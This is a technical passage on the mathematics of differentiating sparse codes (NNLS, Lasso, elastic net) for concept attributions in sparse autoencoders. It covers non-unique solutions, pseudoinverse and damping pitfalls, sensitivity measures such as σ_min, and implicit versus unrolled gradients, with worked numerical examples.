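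Whether the code is unique can depend on the lengths of the atoms. If the third atom is changed to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the other two, it lies on the line through them. With λ = 0.1, every code (0.9 − 0.5t, 0.9 − 0.5t, t) with t from 0 to 1.8 is then optimal, since they all have the same sum. Stretching the atom back to length 1 takes it off the line and makes the code unique again. In two dimensions, atoms of length 1 are always in general position unless two are equal or opposite, because a line meets a circle at most twice. In three dimensions, normalizing the atoms does not guarantee general position, since four atoms of length 1 can lie in one plane.

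Tibshirani also reviews the proof that atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ali and Tibshirani, 2018) extends the result to penalties on combinations of coefficients, such as differences between neighbours, if the penalty leaves few enough combinations free. A learned dictionary isn't a random draw, but training rarely produces the exact coincidences that break general position. Tibshirani expects trouble mainly from discrete data or from processing applied afterwards. For a dictionary, that probably means storing the atoms at low precision, or adding the average of two atoms without rescaling it. With thousands of atoms, there are too many subsets to check general position directly, so the practical test is the rank of the equicorrelation set.

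The gradient of a code can jump even when the code is unique. With λ = 0.1 and a₂ = 1, the gradient of u₁ is (0, 0) until a₁ exceeds a₂ by 0.059, and (1, −1) after that. The jump moves closer to the diagonal a₁ = a₂ as λ shrinks.

### How far one coefficient can move

If the test fails, the coefficient of interest, uᵢ, may still be unique. Any nonnegative code with the same reconstruction also solves NNLS, so two linear programs, which minimize and maximize uᵢ over these codes, give its smallest and largest possible values. In the three-atom example, u₁ can be anything from 0 to 1.

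Tibshirani proposed these bounds for the Lasso and tried them on a small problem with five observations and ten variables, where the fourth variable was the average of the second and third. Two algorithms had returned different active sets, only one of which included the fourth variable.

| Variable | Smallest coefficient | Largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.893 | −0.893 |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.869 |
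| 3 | 0 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.247 |

Variables 3 and 4 are dispensable, meaning that each can be left out of some solution, but no solution leaves out both. Variable 2 is a combination of 3 and 4, yet it appears in every solution because removing it would raise the sum of the coefficients. No coefficient changes sign between solutions, which Tibshirani proves is always true for the Lasso. The sign of a concept's coefficient is therefore a reliable guide to whether the concept counts for or against something, provided that the coefficient is not zero in any solution.

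The coefficient of variable 1 is the same in every solution. This happens whenever an atom is linearly independent of the other tied atoms. As long as the set of tied atoms stays the same, the gradient of that coefficient does not depend on the choice of code either. An attribution therefore does not require the whole code to be unique. If the two bounds agree for the concept under study, including at nearby activations, the rest of the code can be ambiguous without affecting that concept's heatmap.

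### What bilevel theory requires

The optimistic and pessimistic conventions break ties for or against a leader. An attribution has no leader, but we can introduce one whose objective is the coefficient itself. If the leader minimizes u₁, the optimistic value in the three-atom example is the lower bound, max(0, a₁ − a₂), and the pessimistic value is the upper bound, a₁. Their gradients are in the smallest-sum and first-two-atoms rows of the first table. Using this method to pick one heatmap would be cherry-picking, but running both conventions shows how much the choice matters.

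Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, point out that most machine learning software follows neither convention and simply uses whatever solution an algorithm reaches from some starting point. They formalize this as a selection map, a function that takes the inputs and the starting point to one solution. The map has to return a point where the inner objective is flat, and if the starting point is already such a point, the map has to return it unchanged. This is the closest match in the literature to what an attribution pipeline does, because it doesn't assume a preference among the solutions.

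The map that follows the inner objective downhill until the descent stops can be differentiated if the objective is smooth, grows without limit in every direction, and has a set of solutions that keeps its shape as the inputs change (the parametric Morse–Bott property). If the descent starts at a minimizer, the derivative is the usual implicit formula with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse. For ordinary least squares, this derivative is D⁺, the pseudoinverse of the whole dictionary.

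Sparse codes meet these assumptions only in part. Least squares without constraints keeps the shape of its solution set, but its objective is flat in some directions when there are more atoms than coordinates. The nonnegativity constraint causes more trouble. When projected gradient descent starts from the code (1, 1, 0), raising a₁ to 1.1 moves the code to (1.075, 0.975, 0.035), so the first coefficient, u₁, has a slope of 0.75. Lowering a₁ to 0.9 would make the third coefficient negative, but the constraint keeps it at zero and the code ends at (0.9, 1, 0), which gives u₁ a slope of 1. Because the slopes differ, u₁ has no derivative at a₁ = 1. The theory does apply at codes where all the tied atoms are active, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.707).

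When the code is not unique, the solver's starting point helps determine which code it returns. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) compares cold starts, which solve the inner problem afresh each time, with warm starts, which continue from the previous solution. Cold-started gradient descent has the same well-known bias toward small norms as ordinary training, while a warm start tends to stay near its starting point. If the inner problem is strongly convex, it has only one solution and the two are equivalent. For NNLS, the minimum-norm result is certain only if no coefficient gets stopped at zero on the way. If a pipeline reuses the last image's code to save time and codes are not unique, its heatmaps can depend on the order of the images. Starting from an encoder's output makes the starting point a function of the activation, which adds another term to the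 derivative.

*Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) allows several solutions but requires each to be isolated. It assumes that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible wherever the inner objective has zero gradient. Each solution then follows its own smooth branch as the inputs change, and one can differentiate along that branch. This condition doesn't help with a fixed dictionary, because the matrix is DᵀD, which is the same for every code. If DᵀD is invertible, the code is already unique, and if it isn't, the solutions without constraints form a continuum. When NNLS or Lasso has several solutions, they aren't isolated either, because any weighted average of two optimal codes is also optimal.

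Solla and Royset (2026) come much closer to sparse coding in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, because they allow absolute-value penalties and linear inequality constraints. They prove that the solution is unique and varies smoothly near a given input under three conditions. For NNLS, one condition always holds, and the other two amount to the familiar requirement that the active atoms are linearly independent and no inactive atom is tied. An attribution pipeline can check both with one matrix multiplication and one rank computation.

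Where the conditions fail, Solla and Royset add a small penalty on squared coefficients and smooth out the constraint or penalty, so that the altered problem has one solution for every input. They then let the alterations shrink and prove that their algorithm's results carry over to the original problem if either the solution is well behaved at the limit or the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values agree nearby. In the second case, the choice of solution didn't matter to the leader, but the guarantee is weaker. With u₁ as the leader's objective, this case occurs when the two bounds on the coefficient coincide.

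### Does a pseudoinverse settle the matter?

The pseudoinverse D⁺ always exists and gives a single answer, but that answer is the derivative of the minimum-norm code. If the pipeline reports a different code, the gradient and the coefficient next to it come from different rules for choosing the code.

The strongest argument for the pseudoinverse comes from Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*. They prove that, under optimistic selection, the inner problem can have many solutions as long as the leader has a unique favourite among them. The derivative of the leader's objective then has an explicit formula, which uses the pseudoinverse of the second-derivative matrix at the favourite. If the favourite is also non-degenerate (the leader's objective curves upward in every direction along the set of solutions), the favourite itself moves smoothly.

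Both conditions matter. In one of their examples, the solutions form a circle, and the leader's preferred solution jumps from one side to the other whenever a certain quantity changes sign. Every function in the example is smooth, but the leader's objective has a kink at each jump, and there are infinitely many jumps in an arbitrarily small interval.

Applying this result to attribution pipelines raises two problems. First, Masiha and colleagues assume that the set of solutions has no boundary, like a circle. The solutions of NNLS or the Lasso form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and in the three-atom example it is a line segment with two ends. A rule such as "smallest sum" selects one of those ends, where the theorem doesn't apply.

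The second problem remains even away from the ends of the segment. The formula gives the derivative of the leader's objective, but an attribution requires the derivative of a coefficient. Suppose a researcher wants to discourage the third atom and picks the code with the smallest u₁² + u₂² + 4u₃². At (1, 1) this gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.283), a unique and non-degenerate choice in the middle of the segment. The true gradient of its first coefficient is (0.9, −0.1), but the pseudoinverse gives (0.75, −0.25).

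The two derivatives differ because the selected code moves along the segment. When the activation changes, the segment shifts and the selected code also slides to a new place on it, but the pseudoinverse includes only the shift. At the selected code, sliding has no first-order effect on the leader's objective, so the pseudoinverse is still exact for that objective. Here the objective changes at a rate of 1.6 as a₁ rises, with either derivative. Sliding does change the first coefficient, so the pseudoinverse gives the wrong derivative for it.

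Masiha and colleagues used a practical variant of their method to choose the mix of training data for language models, and it had the best scores on two mathematics benchmarks with each model they tried. This is good evidence that selecting before differentiating helps an optimizer, but little evidence about whether the derivative of a single coefficient is right.

*On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) does allow constraints, and its conditions show which quantities are safe to differentiate. It adds a small multiple σ of the leader's objective to the inner problem. Its pseudoinverse formula requires that the set of solutions doesn't jump when the input or σ changes slightly, and that at least one solution has no inactive ties. The three-atom example fails the first condition when the leader's objective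 is u₁, because the whole segment is optimal at σ = 0, but for any positive σ the solutions are all close to the end where u₁ is zero. If the leader's objective depends on the code only through the reconstruction Du, the segment shifts only slightly and the formula holds.

The pseudoinverse also jumps when the rank changes. If two atoms are both (1, 0), the pseudoinverse divides the credit between them, and the first coefficient has the gradient (0.5, 0). Rotating the second atom by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, raises the rank from one to two and changes the gradient to (1, −100). Numerical routines treat singular values below some cutoff as zero, so for nearly identical atoms the gradient depends on the cutoff, a setting few users have thought about. Here a relative cutoff of 0.01 gives roughly (0.5, 0), and a cutoff of 0.001 gives (1, −100).

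A smoother alternative is to add a small penalty on squared coefficients, which makes the code unique. As the penalty shrinks, the code approaches the minimum-norm solution. Tibshirani proves this convergence for the Lasso at almost every activation. The rule is reasonable as long as both the coefficients and the gradient are computed with it and the write-up names it. But it has its own bias, because it spreads a concept over all the atoms that could express it, which is the opposite of what people usually want from a sparse code.

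### What all the optimal codes share

In both NNLS and the Lasso, every optimal code gives the same reconstruction Du. In the three-atom example, Du equals the activation whenever the activation is near (1, 1), so its derivative is the identity matrix under every rule in the first table. Anything computed from the reconstruction alone is equally safe to differentiate, including the network's output when the rest of the network runs on Du.

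The output's derivative with respect to a coefficient is also safe, since it depends only on the atom and the reconstruction, but multiplying it by the coefficient gives a score that can depend on which optimal code is used. Suppose the output is 3a₁ + a₂. Its derivatives with respect to the three coefficients are 3, 1 and 2.83 for every optimal code. Multiplying these by the coefficients gives importance scores of (3, 1, 0) for the first code in the table, (1.5, 0.5, 2) for the minimum-norm code and (0, 0, 4) for the smallest-sum code. The scores total 4 each time, but the first concept ranks first under the first code, ranks second under the minimum-norm code, and scores zero under the smallest-sum code.

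The optimal value, meaning the smallest achievable error plus any penalty, has a dependable derivative as well. This follows from Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions of the form

V(a) = minimum of φ(a, u) over all u in a set U.

The set U has to be closed and bounded and can't depend on a, and both φ and ∂φ/∂a have to be continuous. If ∂φ/∂a then has the same value at every optimal u, V is differentiable at a and that value is its derivative. So one can hold the code fixed and differentiate only where a appears explicitly, without computing ∂u/∂a.

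With a frozen dictionary, NNLS and the Lasso both qualify. The activation appears only in ½‖a − Du‖², whose derivative is a − Du, the part of the activation that the code fails to reconstruct. This is the same for every optimal code. The set of nonnegative codes is unbounded, but capping the coefficients at a large number makes it bounded without changing the optimal value. The gradient of the optimal value is also smoother than the gradient of a coefficient. In the Lasso example with λ = 0.1, the gradient of u₁ jumps from (0, 0) to (1, −1) when a₁ exceeds a₂ by 0.059. The gradient of the optimal value moves continuously from (0.071, 0.071) where a₁ = a₂ to (0.1, 0.041) at the point of the jump, and stays constant as a₁ increases further.

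*Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same shortcut in training. At each step, the method solves for a network's last layer exactly, then updates the earlier layers while treating the solved weights as constants. The gradient is exact because the loss has zero gradient with respect to those weights, and the shortcut avoids backpropagating through a matrix inverse. It works only for the objective that the inner problem minimized. Applied to a coefficient, it would give a zero gradient, because the activation doesn't appear explicitly in u₁.

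The optimal value has a narrower use in explanations than a coefficient does. Its gradient, backpropagated to the image, shows which pixels make the activation harder for the dictionary to fit. This can help to find inputs that the concepts don't cover, but the gradient cannot locate any one concept.

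## Measuring how sensitive the code is to small changes

Two nearly identical atoms can pass the rank test and still produce gradients that are useless as explanations, because a tiny change in the activation can replace a large amount of one atom with the same amount of the other.

The smallest singular value of the active atoms, σ_min, measures this danger. Take a change to the code of length 1, meaning that its squared entries add up to 1, and see how far the reconstruction moves. Most changes move it a fair distance, but raising one atom while lowering its near-duplicate barely moves it at all. σ_min is the shortest distance that any change of length 1 can produce. Conversely, if the activation moves by σ_min in that direction, the code has to move by 1 to follow it. The norm of the Jacobian D_S⁺, which is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the activation, is therefore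 1/σ_min. (σ_min² is also the smallest eigenvalue of D_SᵀD_S.)

### Two atoms a tenth of a radian apart

Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.995, 0.0998). Both have length 1, and the angle between them is 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The activation (1.995, 0.0998) has the code (1, 1), and the gradients are

∂u₁/∂a = (1, −9.97)

∂u₂/∂a = (0, 10.02)

∂(u₁ + u₂)/∂a = (1, 0.05).

Here σ_min is 0.0707, so the Jacobian's norm is 14.1. If the activation moves by 0.01, or half a percent of its length, in the most sensitive direction, the code changes from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1).

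The two heatmaps have nearly opposite values. A pixel that raises both coordinates by 0.1 gets −0.90 for the first concept and +1.00 for the second. Someone who looks only at the first heatmap would conclude that the pixel counts heavily against that concept. The attribution for the sum is 0.105, and it hardly depends on the angle between the atoms. So the pipeline can reliably identify where the pair's shared content comes from, but not which of the two atoms to attribute it to.

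A singular value routine also returns the change to the code that produces σ_min. Here that change is (0.71, −0.71), and its large entries identify the coefficients that trade off against each other. The magnification does not affect a weighted sum of coefficients if the weights are perpendicular to this vector, as (1, 1) is.

### Which atoms to include

The calculation has to use only the atoms that are active on the given input. If we add a third atom, (0, 1), to the example, a Lasso with a small penalty still uses only the first two atoms at the same activation, and the gradient of u₁ is still (1, −9.97). But the smallest nonzero singular value of the whole dictionary rises to exactly 1, which would wrongly suggest that the code is not very sensitive to small changes.

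When a dictionary's atoms are linearly independent, as CRAFT's 25 usually are, the σ_min of the whole dictionary is a safe lower bound for every image, because removing atoms never lowers σ_min. One calculation therefore covers every image if the bound is high enough, though individual images may still be fine if it is not.

Cosines between pairs of atoms can't replace σ_min as a measure of sensitivity. For the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.705, 0.705, 0.077), no pair has a cosine above 0.705, but the third atom lies almost in the plane of the other two, and its coefficient has the gradient (0, 0, 13). Adding all three coefficients only partly reduces this sensitivity, since the sum has the gradient (1, 1, −5.3). The stable combinations are less obvious ones such as u₁ + 0.705u₃, whose gradient is (1, 0, 0).

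σ_min describes the worst case over the whole code, and the concept under study may be nowhere near it. The length of a single coefficient's gradient is one over the distance from its atom to the span of the other active atoms. If two other atoms are near-duplicates, that need not affect this one. The check costs nothing, because the pipeline has already computed the gradient.

The condition number of D_SᵀD_S is a more familiar diagnostic, and it is 399 for the pair above, but it can also be large for harmless reasons. If 25 atoms of length 1 all have cosines of 0.64 with each other (about what random Gaussian vectors have after taking the absolute values of their entries), the condition number is 45 but the Jacobian's norm is only 1.67. The atoms' shared direction increases the largest eigenvalue, which does not harm the gradient. Unequal lengths also increase the condition number. The perpendicular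 atoms (1, 0) and (0, 0.01) have a condition number of 10,000 even though they don't compete. For attributions, it is better to scale the atoms to length 1 and use σ_min.

### What damping changes

The usual numerical remedy is damping, which turns the derivative into (D_SᵀD_S + δI)⁻¹D_Sᵀ for some small constant δ. (Influence estimates use the same device on a different matrix.) With δ = 0.1, the norm in the example drops from 14.1 to 0.67. But the new matrix is the derivative of a different code, the one that the damped system would have produced:

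| δ | Damped code where the exact code is (1, 1) | Damped code where the exact code is (1.5, 0.5) | Gradient of u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, −9.97) |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.42, 0.58) | (0.92, −8.30) |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.16, 0.83) | (0.66, −3.30) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.98, 0.93) | (0.50, −0.45) |

At δ = 0.1, damping keeps 95% of the sum of the two coefficients and 5% of their difference. At the code (1, 1) the coefficients are equal, so the damped code is almost right even though the gradient has changed drastically. At (1.5, 0.5) the damped code is also clearly wrong, because damping removes most of the difference between the coefficients.

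The damped gradient is stable because it largely fails to distinguish the atoms. Its dot products with d₁ and d₂ are 0.50 and 0.45, where an exact gradient would give 1 and 0. Damping changes the gradient of the sum only from (1, 0.05) to (0.95, 0.05). Each atom therefore gets roughly half of the group's attribution, and it would be more candid to report the group's total.

If a pipeline computes coefficients with an undamped solver and gradients from a damped linear system, the gradients are not the derivatives of those coefficients. A quick test for NNLS is to multiply each entry of a coefficient's gradient by the matching entry of the activation and add up the products, because the exact gradient gives a sum equal to the coefficient. With damping δ = 0.1 and the code (1.5, 0.5), the sum for the first coefficient is 0.98 instead of 1.5.

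### The elastic net

The same stabilization is legitimate if it goes into the inner problem, where it affects the code and the gradient alike:

minimize ½‖a − Du‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …) + (δ/2)(u₁² + u₂² + …).

This is the elastic net. On a fixed active set, its Jacobian is the damped matrix, which is now the exact derivative of the code that the pipeline reports. In the ridge regression example of Blondel and colleagues, the user likewise writes the squared penalty into the objective, and the library differentiates that objective's optimality conditions. Because the penalty is part of the objective, the elastic net's tendency to split a concept among near-duplicates is a stated modelling choice.

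In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) train SAEs using an elastic net with a separate weight on each atom's absolute-value penalty. They prove that if those weights stay fixed, the optimal code changes by at most 1/(2√δ) times the change in the activation, for any dictionary. (They write the squared penalty without the ½, so their λ₂ is δ/2.) On a fixed active set, the bound follows from the singular values. The damped matrix scales the direction with singular value σ by σ/(σ² + δ), which is largest at σ = √δ, where it equals 1/(2√δ).

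For δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the code magnifies changes by a factor of at most 1.58. But Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001 in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which raises the bound to 35. The theorem also applies only to the exact solution of the inner problem, not to the encoder's approximation of it.

### Lipschitz bounds for the Lasso

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that moving the input by some small distance moves the solution by at most L times as much. Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel (2022), in *LASSO reloaded*, derive such constants for the Lasso without any added squared penalty. Their condition is the same one that guarantees a unique code: the atoms of the equicorrelation set J, meaning the active atoms and any tied with them, are linearly independent. Near such a point, if the activation and λ both vary,

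L ≤ (1 + ‖a − Du‖/λ) / σ_min(D_J).

With λ fixed, their formula for the directional derivative reduces this bound to 1/σ_min(D_J). For the close pair, the bound falls from 28.3 to 14.1. If every atom in J is also active, the code is continuously differentiable there.

The Lasso's solution map is continuous under the condition of Berk and colleagues, although it can be very steep. Chaudhry and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the map as discontinuous and say this is why SAE encoders have trouble imitating it.

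The set J matters because an inactive atom that is close to becoming active can make the code sensitive to small changes, even when the active-set norm is small. Berk and colleagues give an example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2), the activation (1, 1) and λ = 1. The only solution is (0, 0.25, 0). Its one active atom has length 2, so the active-set calculation gives a norm of 0.5. But all three atoms belong to J, and three atoms in two dimensions are linearly dependent. If λ drops to 0.9, the solution is no longer unique, and the first coefficient can be anything from 0 to 0.1. It is therefore worth computing σ_min both for the active atoms alone and with the nearly tied ones included.

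Varying λ is a poor way to look for this kind of sensitivity. When only λ changes, the code changes at a rate of at most √|J|/σ_min², where |J| is the number of atoms in J. For the close pair, this bound is 283. The code reaches that rate if one coefficient is positive and the other negative. If both are positive, as they always are in a nonnegative code, the rate is 0.71. A researcher who raised λ from 0.01 to 0.02 would see each coefficient fall by 0.005 and might wrongly conclude that the attribution is robust.

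### When the curvature vanishes

For a squared-error fit, the curvature is D_SᵀD_S, which doesn't depend on the activation while the active set stays the same. Other objectives can have zero curvature at the minimum and still have only one solution. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies inner objectives that exceed their minimum by at least a constant times the distance from the solution to the power p. The ordinary well-conditioned case is p = 2. For larger p, the matrix of second derivatives can be singular at the solution.

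One example from Wu and colleagues, with p = 4, is to minimize ¼u⁴ − u sin x over u. The solution is the cube root of sin x. At x = 0 the curvature, 3u², is zero and the slope of the solution is infinite. Moving x from 0 to 0.001 moves the solution to about 0.1, a magnification of 100, and moving x to 0.000001 gives a magnification of 10,000. The magnification grows without limit as the move shrinks, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Wu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the solution moves by at most a constant times the input's movement to the power 1/(p − 1), which is a cube root here.

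They also recover an exact derivative for the outer objective if it varies smoothly with u^(p−1). In the example, u³ equals sin x, whose slope at x = 0 is 1, so an optimizer whose outer objective is u³ can proceed as usual. The theorem does not cover an attribution for u itself, because u is not a smooth function of u³ at zero. Damping would return a finite slope of 1/δ, which is 10 if the user chose δ = 0.1 and 1,000 if the user chose δ = 0.001, and which gives no information about the network.

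NNLS, the Lasso and the elastic net don't have this problem when the active atoms are independent. It can appear when a higher power replaces the squared error, or when a matrix is factorized into a factor times its own transpose. For a single number a, that factorization minimizes ½(a − u²)² over u, and the slope of the nonnegative solution u = √a goes to infinity as a approaches zero.

### How close real atoms are

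For two active atoms of length 1 with cosine c, each coefficient's gradient has length 1/√(1 − c²), and the Jacobian's norm is 1/√(1 − c) when c is positive:

| Cosine | Length of each gradient | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 10.0 |
| 0.995 (0.1 radian) | 10.02 | 14.1 |

The gradients only become extreme when the cosine between two atoms exceeds about 0.9, and most atoms in the SAEs measured so far have no neighbour that close. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, with 4,096 atoms on Pythia 70M. At 32 active atoms per input, their coherence measure, apparently each atom's cosine with its nearest neighbour, had a 90th percentile of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.99. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 atoms, the 90th percentile was between 0.31 and 0.44.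 The maximum rounded to 1.000, which implies a gradient norm of about 45 or more if both atoms are active.

Those Llama dictionaries are unrepresentative of released SAEs, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the auxiliary training losses that normally revive unused atoms, and at least 80% of the atoms never fired. Their elastic-net SAE lowered the maximum to 0.585 at about 32 active atoms, but it explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK.

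Close neighbours are more common among the most important atoms. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counted pairs of atoms with a cosine above 0.7 in more than 600 SAEs, and ranked atoms by dominance, their average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, atoms in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many such neighbours as the average active atom. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found a similar pattern in SAEs trained with gradient information, whose atoms clustered more tightly in directions with a high influence on the model's loss. Atoms with a cosine above 0.7 may well share a meaning, but the table shows that a cosine of 0.7 has only a mild numerical effect.

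A pair of similar atoms does no harm on inputs where only one is active. Zhang and Wang describe two atoms with a cosine of 0.74 in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Across their SAEs, an average of 21.5% of aligned pairs fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one atom's firing positions lay largely within the other's, so when the narrower atom is active, the broader one nearly always is too. These counts come from the SAEs' own encoders, and different atoms may be active together if a researcher keeps the dictionary but solves for the code by optimization.

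The encoder vectors of the "the" and "whose" atoms have a cosine of only 0.21, so backpropagating through the encoder gives two quite different gradients, even without the magnification that comes from inverting D_SᵀD_S. But the atoms have much the same effect downstream. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the network at positions where neither atom was active, both raised the same target word's score by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). It would make sense to group them here too when explaining the output.

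The correlation among all the atoms in a dictionary can be a poor guide to the correlation among the atoms it uses together. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both with the Babel function, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and r others. On images of handwritten digits, an SAE that picks atoms one at a time learned a more correlated dictionary than four one-pass SAEs did, but the atoms it picked for any one image were less correlated. They found the same pattern on large vision models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) suggests that this happens because each new atom has to fit what the earlier ones left over, so the dictionary can contain closely aligned atoms as long as they are not active on the same input. Among the one-pass SAEs, those with more correlated dictionaries also had more correlated active atoms.

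The Babel function also gives a quick safety check. If the absolute cosines between each active atom and all the others add up to at most μ, and μ is below 1, then σ_min is at least √(1 − μ). The check is inconclusive when a sum is 1 or more, as the 25 atoms with cosines of 0.64 show.

The nonnegativity constraint further limits the problem. When two atoms are 0.1 radian apart, NNLS uses both only if the activation lies in the narrow wedge between them. Otherwise it uses at most one, and the large gradients disappear. The example is therefore an extreme case, though real dictionaries contain pairs that close.

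None of these studies reports σ_min for single inputs. Chaudhry and colleagues report condition numbers, with a median above 10¹³ for a plain elastic-net SAE on Pythia 70M, but they pool the active atoms over a whole batch of tokens. Pythia's activations have 512 coordinates, so the matrix is singular once a batch uses more than 512 atoms, even if each token's atoms are well separated. Computing σ_min for one token with 32 active atoms involves a 32-by-32 matrix and takes a fraction of a second.

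## Deciding how accurately to solve and how to differentiate

Iterative solvers usually stop before they reach the exact solution. Implicit differentiation treats the returned code as the exact solution anyway, while unrolled differentiation differentiates through the steps the solver took. As a result, a slightly inaccurate code can still give an exact implicit gradient, and unrolling can give a badly wrong gradient even when the code is exact.

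### A bound for the implicit gradient

Blondel and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an implicit derivative computed at an approximate solution. As before, the equations F(u, a) = 0 define the solution. Write A for −∂F/∂u and B for ∂F/∂a, so that the Jacobian J solves AJ = B. The bound uses four constants, which have to hold everywhere within some distance ε of the exact solution:

- α is a lower limit on how much A stretches any vector. If A is nearly singular, α is close to zero.
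- γ is the most that A can change per unit of distance from the exact solution.
- β is the same limit for B.
- R is an upper limit on the size of B at the exact solution.

If the returned solution is at a distance e from the exact one, and e is at most ε, then

error of the Jacobian ≤ (β/α + γR/α²) × e.

The proof takes one subtraction. With hats for quantities at the returned solution, ÂĴ = B̂ and AJ = B, so

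Â(Ĵ − J) = (B̂ − B) − (Â − A)J.

The first term on the right is at most βe. The second is at most γe times the size of J, which is at most R/α. Multiplying by the inverse of Â increases these bounds by a factor of at most 1/α, which gives the theorem. Poor conditioning affects the second term twice because it inflates both the true Jacobian and the effect of any error in A.

The bound can be close to the actual error, as in the earlier example u² = a. At a = 4, the solution is 2 and its slope is 0.25. If the solver returns 2.1, the formula gives a slope of 1/4.2 = 0.238, an error of 0.012. With β = 0, γ = 2, R = 1 and α = 3.8 (the smallest value of 2u within 0.1 of the solution), the bound is 0.014.

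### Exact once the active set is right

For a fixed dictionary, A is D_SᵀD_S and B is D_Sᵀ on the active set. Neither contains the coefficients, so β and γ are zero, which makes the error bound zero. The implicit gradient is therefore exact as long as the right atoms are active, even if the solver stops with every coefficient off by 10%.

When a solver selects the wrong atoms, the error in the gradient does not shrink with the error in the code. For example, with atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and activation (1.8, 1.3), the exact code is (0.067, 2.167), and the gradient of its first coefficient is (1, −1.333). An active-set solver starts with the second atom, which matches the activation best, and gets the code (0, 2.22). There v₁ is −0.024, so adding some of the first atom would still improve the fit, but a solver with a tolerance of 0.03 stops. Its code accounts for 99.97% of the activation's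 squared length, but the gradient of the first coefficient is (0, 0).

The form of the optimality conditions also matters because the KKT form, unlike the projected-gradient form, uses the dual variables (the multipliers), which should be zero for active atoms. If the solver returns a multiplier vᵢ that isn't quite zero, the term vᵢduᵢ stays in the derivative of uᵢvᵢ = 0 and adds vᵢ/uᵢ to the diagonal of D_SᵀD_S. A positive error in the multiplier therefore adds unintended damping, while a negative error pushes the matrix towards singularity.

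This can be severe for the near-duplicate atoms used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0998). Their sum has the code (1, 1), and the gradient for u₁ is (1, −9.97). If the solver returns (0.999, 0.999) and the pipeline computes the multipliers from that code, both multipliers are −0.002 and the KKT form gives a gradient of (1.33, −16.6). If the solver returns (0.9975, 0.9975), which is 0.25% from the right answer, the matrix is practically singular.

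The theorem's bound allows for this. With γ = 1, R = 1.41 and α = 0.0035 at the exact solution, the factor in front of e is about 113,000. The actual magnification at (0.999, 0.999) is about 3,000, which is far below the bound but still large. This magnification is easy to avoid, because setting the multipliers of the active atoms to exactly zero before differentiating, or using the projected-gradient form, gives D_S⁺ again.

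### The right code with the wrong gradient

Now solve the same near-duplicate problem by gradient descent from zero, with step size 1/L, where L = 1.995 is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The first step lands exactly on (1, 1), and the code never changes again. The gradient from backpropagating through the steps is another matter:

| Steps | Code | Unrolled gradient of u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.00) |
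| 20 | (1, 1) | (0.52, −0.46) |
| 100 | (1, 1) | (0.61, −2.19) |
| 500 | (1, 1) | (0.86, −7.11) |
| 2,000 | (1, 1) | (1.00, −9.90) |

The code is right so early because this activation contains equal amounts of the two atoms, so the coefficients in the code (1, 1) have no difference to find. Gradient descent finds the sum of the two coefficients in one step, but closes only 0.25% of the remaining gap in their difference per step. The derivative describes what the solver would return for slightly different activations, most of which have unequal coefficients. After 20 steps, the solver would have found only 4.9% of the difference between them.

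Stopping early is thus another form of accidental damping. The gradient after 20 steps is close to the (0.50, −0.45) that explicit damping with δ = 0.1 gave. The quick test for damping does not detect this, because the unrolled solver is a linear function of the activation here, so the test gives exactly the coefficient, 1. The dot products with the atoms do show the problem, since they are 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 1 and 0.

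Blondel and colleagues found the same ranking on real data. They ran gradient descent on a ridge regression for a diabetes dataset, stopped it after different numbers of steps, and compared both derivatives with the exact one. The implicit derivative's error closely followed the theoretical bound, while the unrolled derivative was much less accurate for the same error in the solution. But they differentiated with respect to the penalty. Changing the penalty changes the problem's curvature, which puts unrolling at a further disadvantage.

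### The curse of unrolling

Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, found that the error of an unrolled derivative can grow for many steps before it starts to fall, even while the solution steadily improves. One variable is enough to see how. Minimize

½θu² − bu,

whose solution is b/θ. Here b plays the part of the activation and θ sets the curvature, as the dictionary does in a sparse code. Let both equal 1 and run gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1.9, which overshoots the solution each time but still converges.

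| Steps | Error in u | Error in ∂u/∂b | Error in ∂u/∂θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 5.6 |
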